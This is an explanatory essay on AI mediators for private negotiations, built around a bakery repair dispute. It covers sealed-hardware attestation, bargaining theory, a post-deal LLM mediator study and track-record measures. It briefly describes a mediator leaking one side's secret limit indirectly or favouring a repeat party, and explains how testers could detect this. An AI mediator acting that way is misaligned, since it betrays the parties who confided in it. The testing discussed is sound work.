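The experiment is only a partial guide to disputes over money. Someone discussing the voting age has little reason to hide an opinion, although people might exaggerate how much they dislike a statement. The Habermas Machine limits the effect of exaggeration by counting rankings instead of strength of feeling. The builder and the owner have much more to hide, because if the builder admits that $31,000 would be enough, the owner will probably offer $31,000.

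### A mediator in sealed hardware

One proposal is to run the mediator inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't look into. For the bakery, it would work like this:

1. The builder and the owner agree on the exact program, including the language model, its instructions and what it may reveal.
2. The hardware issues a signed report, called an attestation, with a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Each side checks it against the program they agreed on.
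3. Each side encrypts its secret position so that only the sealed program can read it. The builder would accept $31,000, and the owner would pay up to $35,000.
4. The model looks for terms that both would accept. A simple program could compare two numbers, but a language model can also deal with conditions, such as a higher price if the builder reseals the roof first.
5. The program reveals only whether a deal exists and, if so, its terms.
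6. If there is no deal, the program erases everything.

*NDAI Agreements* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for selling an invention, which a buyer could steal once the seller had explained it. Each side sends an AI agent into the sealed hardware, and the buyer's agent has a spending limit. If either agent leaves without a deal, the hardware deletes the session.

Even a yes or no answer reveals some information. If the builder's limit is $36,000 and the answer is no, the builder learns that the owner won't pay that much. If the owner could keep trying different limits, each answer would halve the range in which the builder's limit might lie, and ten answers would narrow a $40,000 range to about $39. The program should therefore accept only one position from each side. The terms of a deal can also reveal what the other side reported. If the model always picks the midpoint, $33,000 here,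 an owner who reported $35,000 can work out that the builder reported $31,000.

### What attestation proves

Attestation proves which code ran and on what kind of hardware. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that users can verify the model's hash before they share anything sensitive. This would solve a problem with track records, because it ties each mediation to one exact version of the model, which the institution can't secretly replace.

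Attestation doesn't prove that the model is impartial. If the agreed model tends to side with whoever writes more fluently, the hardware will run it with that bias. Attestation also doesn't show that the instructions are fair, that the model follows them, or that the builder's $31,000 figure is true. People would have to test the model for bias separately, as they would an arbiter.

The secrecy also has limits. *zk-Agreements* (2025) assumes that nobody physically tampers with the hardware, and it doesn't address leaks that the hardware fails to prevent. Researchers have demonstrated some of these leaks, for instance by timing a processor's memory. Forethought thinks the security that high-stakes negotiations need isn't possible today. An AI agent bargaining inside the hardware also has to judge whether it is really there. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) sets up scenarios in which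 a model is either only told that its environment is secure or also given a tool to check the attestation. Anyone can write that an environment is secure, so a cautious agent should check the attestation if it can.

An alternative is to split each secret between two computers. The builder's $31,000 could be stored as 87,412 on one and −56,412 on the other, and the computers could calculate with their parts without either having the total. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) describes a negotiation system of this kind. Its two servers can recover every secret if they collude.

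### Why some good deals fail with any mediator

Perfect secrecy wouldn't give the parties a reason to tell the mediator the truth. If the mediator sets the price halfway between the reported limits, a builder who claims to need $33,000 instead of $31,000 gets $34,000 instead of $33,000. The owner can gain in the same way by reporting less than $35,000. If they both exaggerate too much, the mediator will find no deal even though one exists.

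Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no clever set of rules removes this problem. In their setting, a seller owns something that a buyer may want, and each knows only what it is worth to them. In their main example, both values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of each other. The buyer's value is higher half of the time, and a perfect mediator would arrange a trade in every one of those cases. If d is the gap between the two values, the average gain over all pairs would be

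∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6.

A mediator with money to spend could achieve this by charging the buyer the seller's value and paying the seller the buyer's value. Neither could gain by lying, because a person's report would affect whether they trade but not their price. But the seller would receive d more than the buyer paid on every trade, so someone would have to contribute 1/6 per pair on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no scheme can secure every worthwhile trade with a smaller subsidy.

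Without a subsidy, the best voluntary scheme trades only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain is then

∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

which is 27/32 of the possible 1/6, or about 84%. The lost trades are the least valuable ones, but there are many of them. Of every 16 pairs who could have gained from a trade, seven don't make one.

A simple procedure reaches this limit. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a seller with value s does best to ask for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value b does best to offer 2b/3 + 1/12, when each expects the other to bid this way.

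The same logic applies to a settlement, where the lowest payment the builder would accept is the seller's value and the highest the owner would pay is the buyer's. Suppose each could be anywhere between $20,000 and $40,000. The builder, who would accept $31,000, asks for about $32,300. The owner, who would pay $35,000, offers about $31,700. They don't settle, although any price between $31,000 and $35,000 would have suited both. The best scheme produces a settlement only when the owner's limit is at least $5,000 above the builder's, and here the gap is $4,000.

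A more capable AI mediator can't avoid this, because the proof covers every possible procedure. Any way of bargaining, with or without a mediator, has an equivalent in which both sides honestly report their values to a coordinator, so if no coordinator can be perfect, no other procedure can be either. The size of the loss depends on the range of likely values. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best scheme always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher share can be guaranteed in every case.

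A good mediator can change the situation so that the theorem's assumptions no longer hold. The theorem assumes that nobody else can observe the two values, that the parties care only about their own gains, and that their possible values overlap without gaps. A mediator could ask for the builder's supplier invoices, which would narrow the range of believable claims. People may also be more honest than the theorem assumes. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes do better by misleading its proposed mediator, and hopes to make this rare or unprofitable.

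### Sharing secrets after the price is settled

A mediator can also wait to ask for private information until sharing it is safer. A buyer who urgently needs a web address for a product launch will hide the deadline while negotiating the price, because the seller could hold out for more. Once they have agreed on a price, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

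Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested an AI mediator with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately after they had reached a deal, then proposed a revised deal that took effect only if both accepted. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. Average satisfaction was 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 among people without the mediator. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals, and the additions were mostly practical terms, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer.

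Earlier software for the same purpose did much worse. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it, partly because they had to reopen the negotiation themselves.

Acceptance is a kind of settlement rate, though, so it deserves the same suspicion. The comparison group had no interview and no friendly offer of a better deal, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention. The participants also knew that they weren't competing with each other for their bonuses. The method also helps only people who have already agreed, so it can't help a builder and an owner who gave up at $32,300 and $31,700.

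### What a mediator's record should contain

Either side can refuse a mediated agreement, so nobody has to decide whether it was legally correct. A useful track record for a mediator would instead show what happened to the parties afterwards, including those who didn't settle.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | Count agreements that the parties kept, renegotiated or took to court within a year | A poor party may keep a bad agreement because suing costs too much |
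| Distribution of gains | Compare the price with both sides' private limits, and report it by type of party | The limits may be false |
| Confidentiality breaches | Count complaints, and test the mediator with invented secrets | A party may never find out about a leak |
| Later regret | Ask both sides after a week and after a year whether they would sign again | Unhappy people may not reply |

Durability is the easiest to measure, because courts already hold much of the data. *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, by Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, used court data to compare small claims settled through mediation or a similar process with claims that went to trial. The settled cases were less likely to return to court for enforcement within a year.

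How the gains are split matters most when one side uses the same mediator repeatedly. If the builder would take $31,000 and the owner would pay $35,000, they have $4,000 to share, and a price of $31,500 gives the owner 87.5% of it. One such result is weak evidence of bias, but if a company gets 87.5% on average across thousands of complaints, the mediator favours the company, even though every customer agreed to the settlement.

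Leaks are harder to find because they may be indirect. A mediator that has heard the builder's limit could avoid stating it but still suggest that the owner "try something in the low thirties". Testers could run the bakery dispute many times, changing only the builder's secret limit, and see whether the mediator's advice to the owner changes. Some risk would remain even if they found no leaks, as with an arbiter's errors, so the institution should publish the number of tests. It also has to decide how much the advice may change, because a mediator that never used confidential information in its suggestions would leak nothing but give the parties no reason to confide in it.
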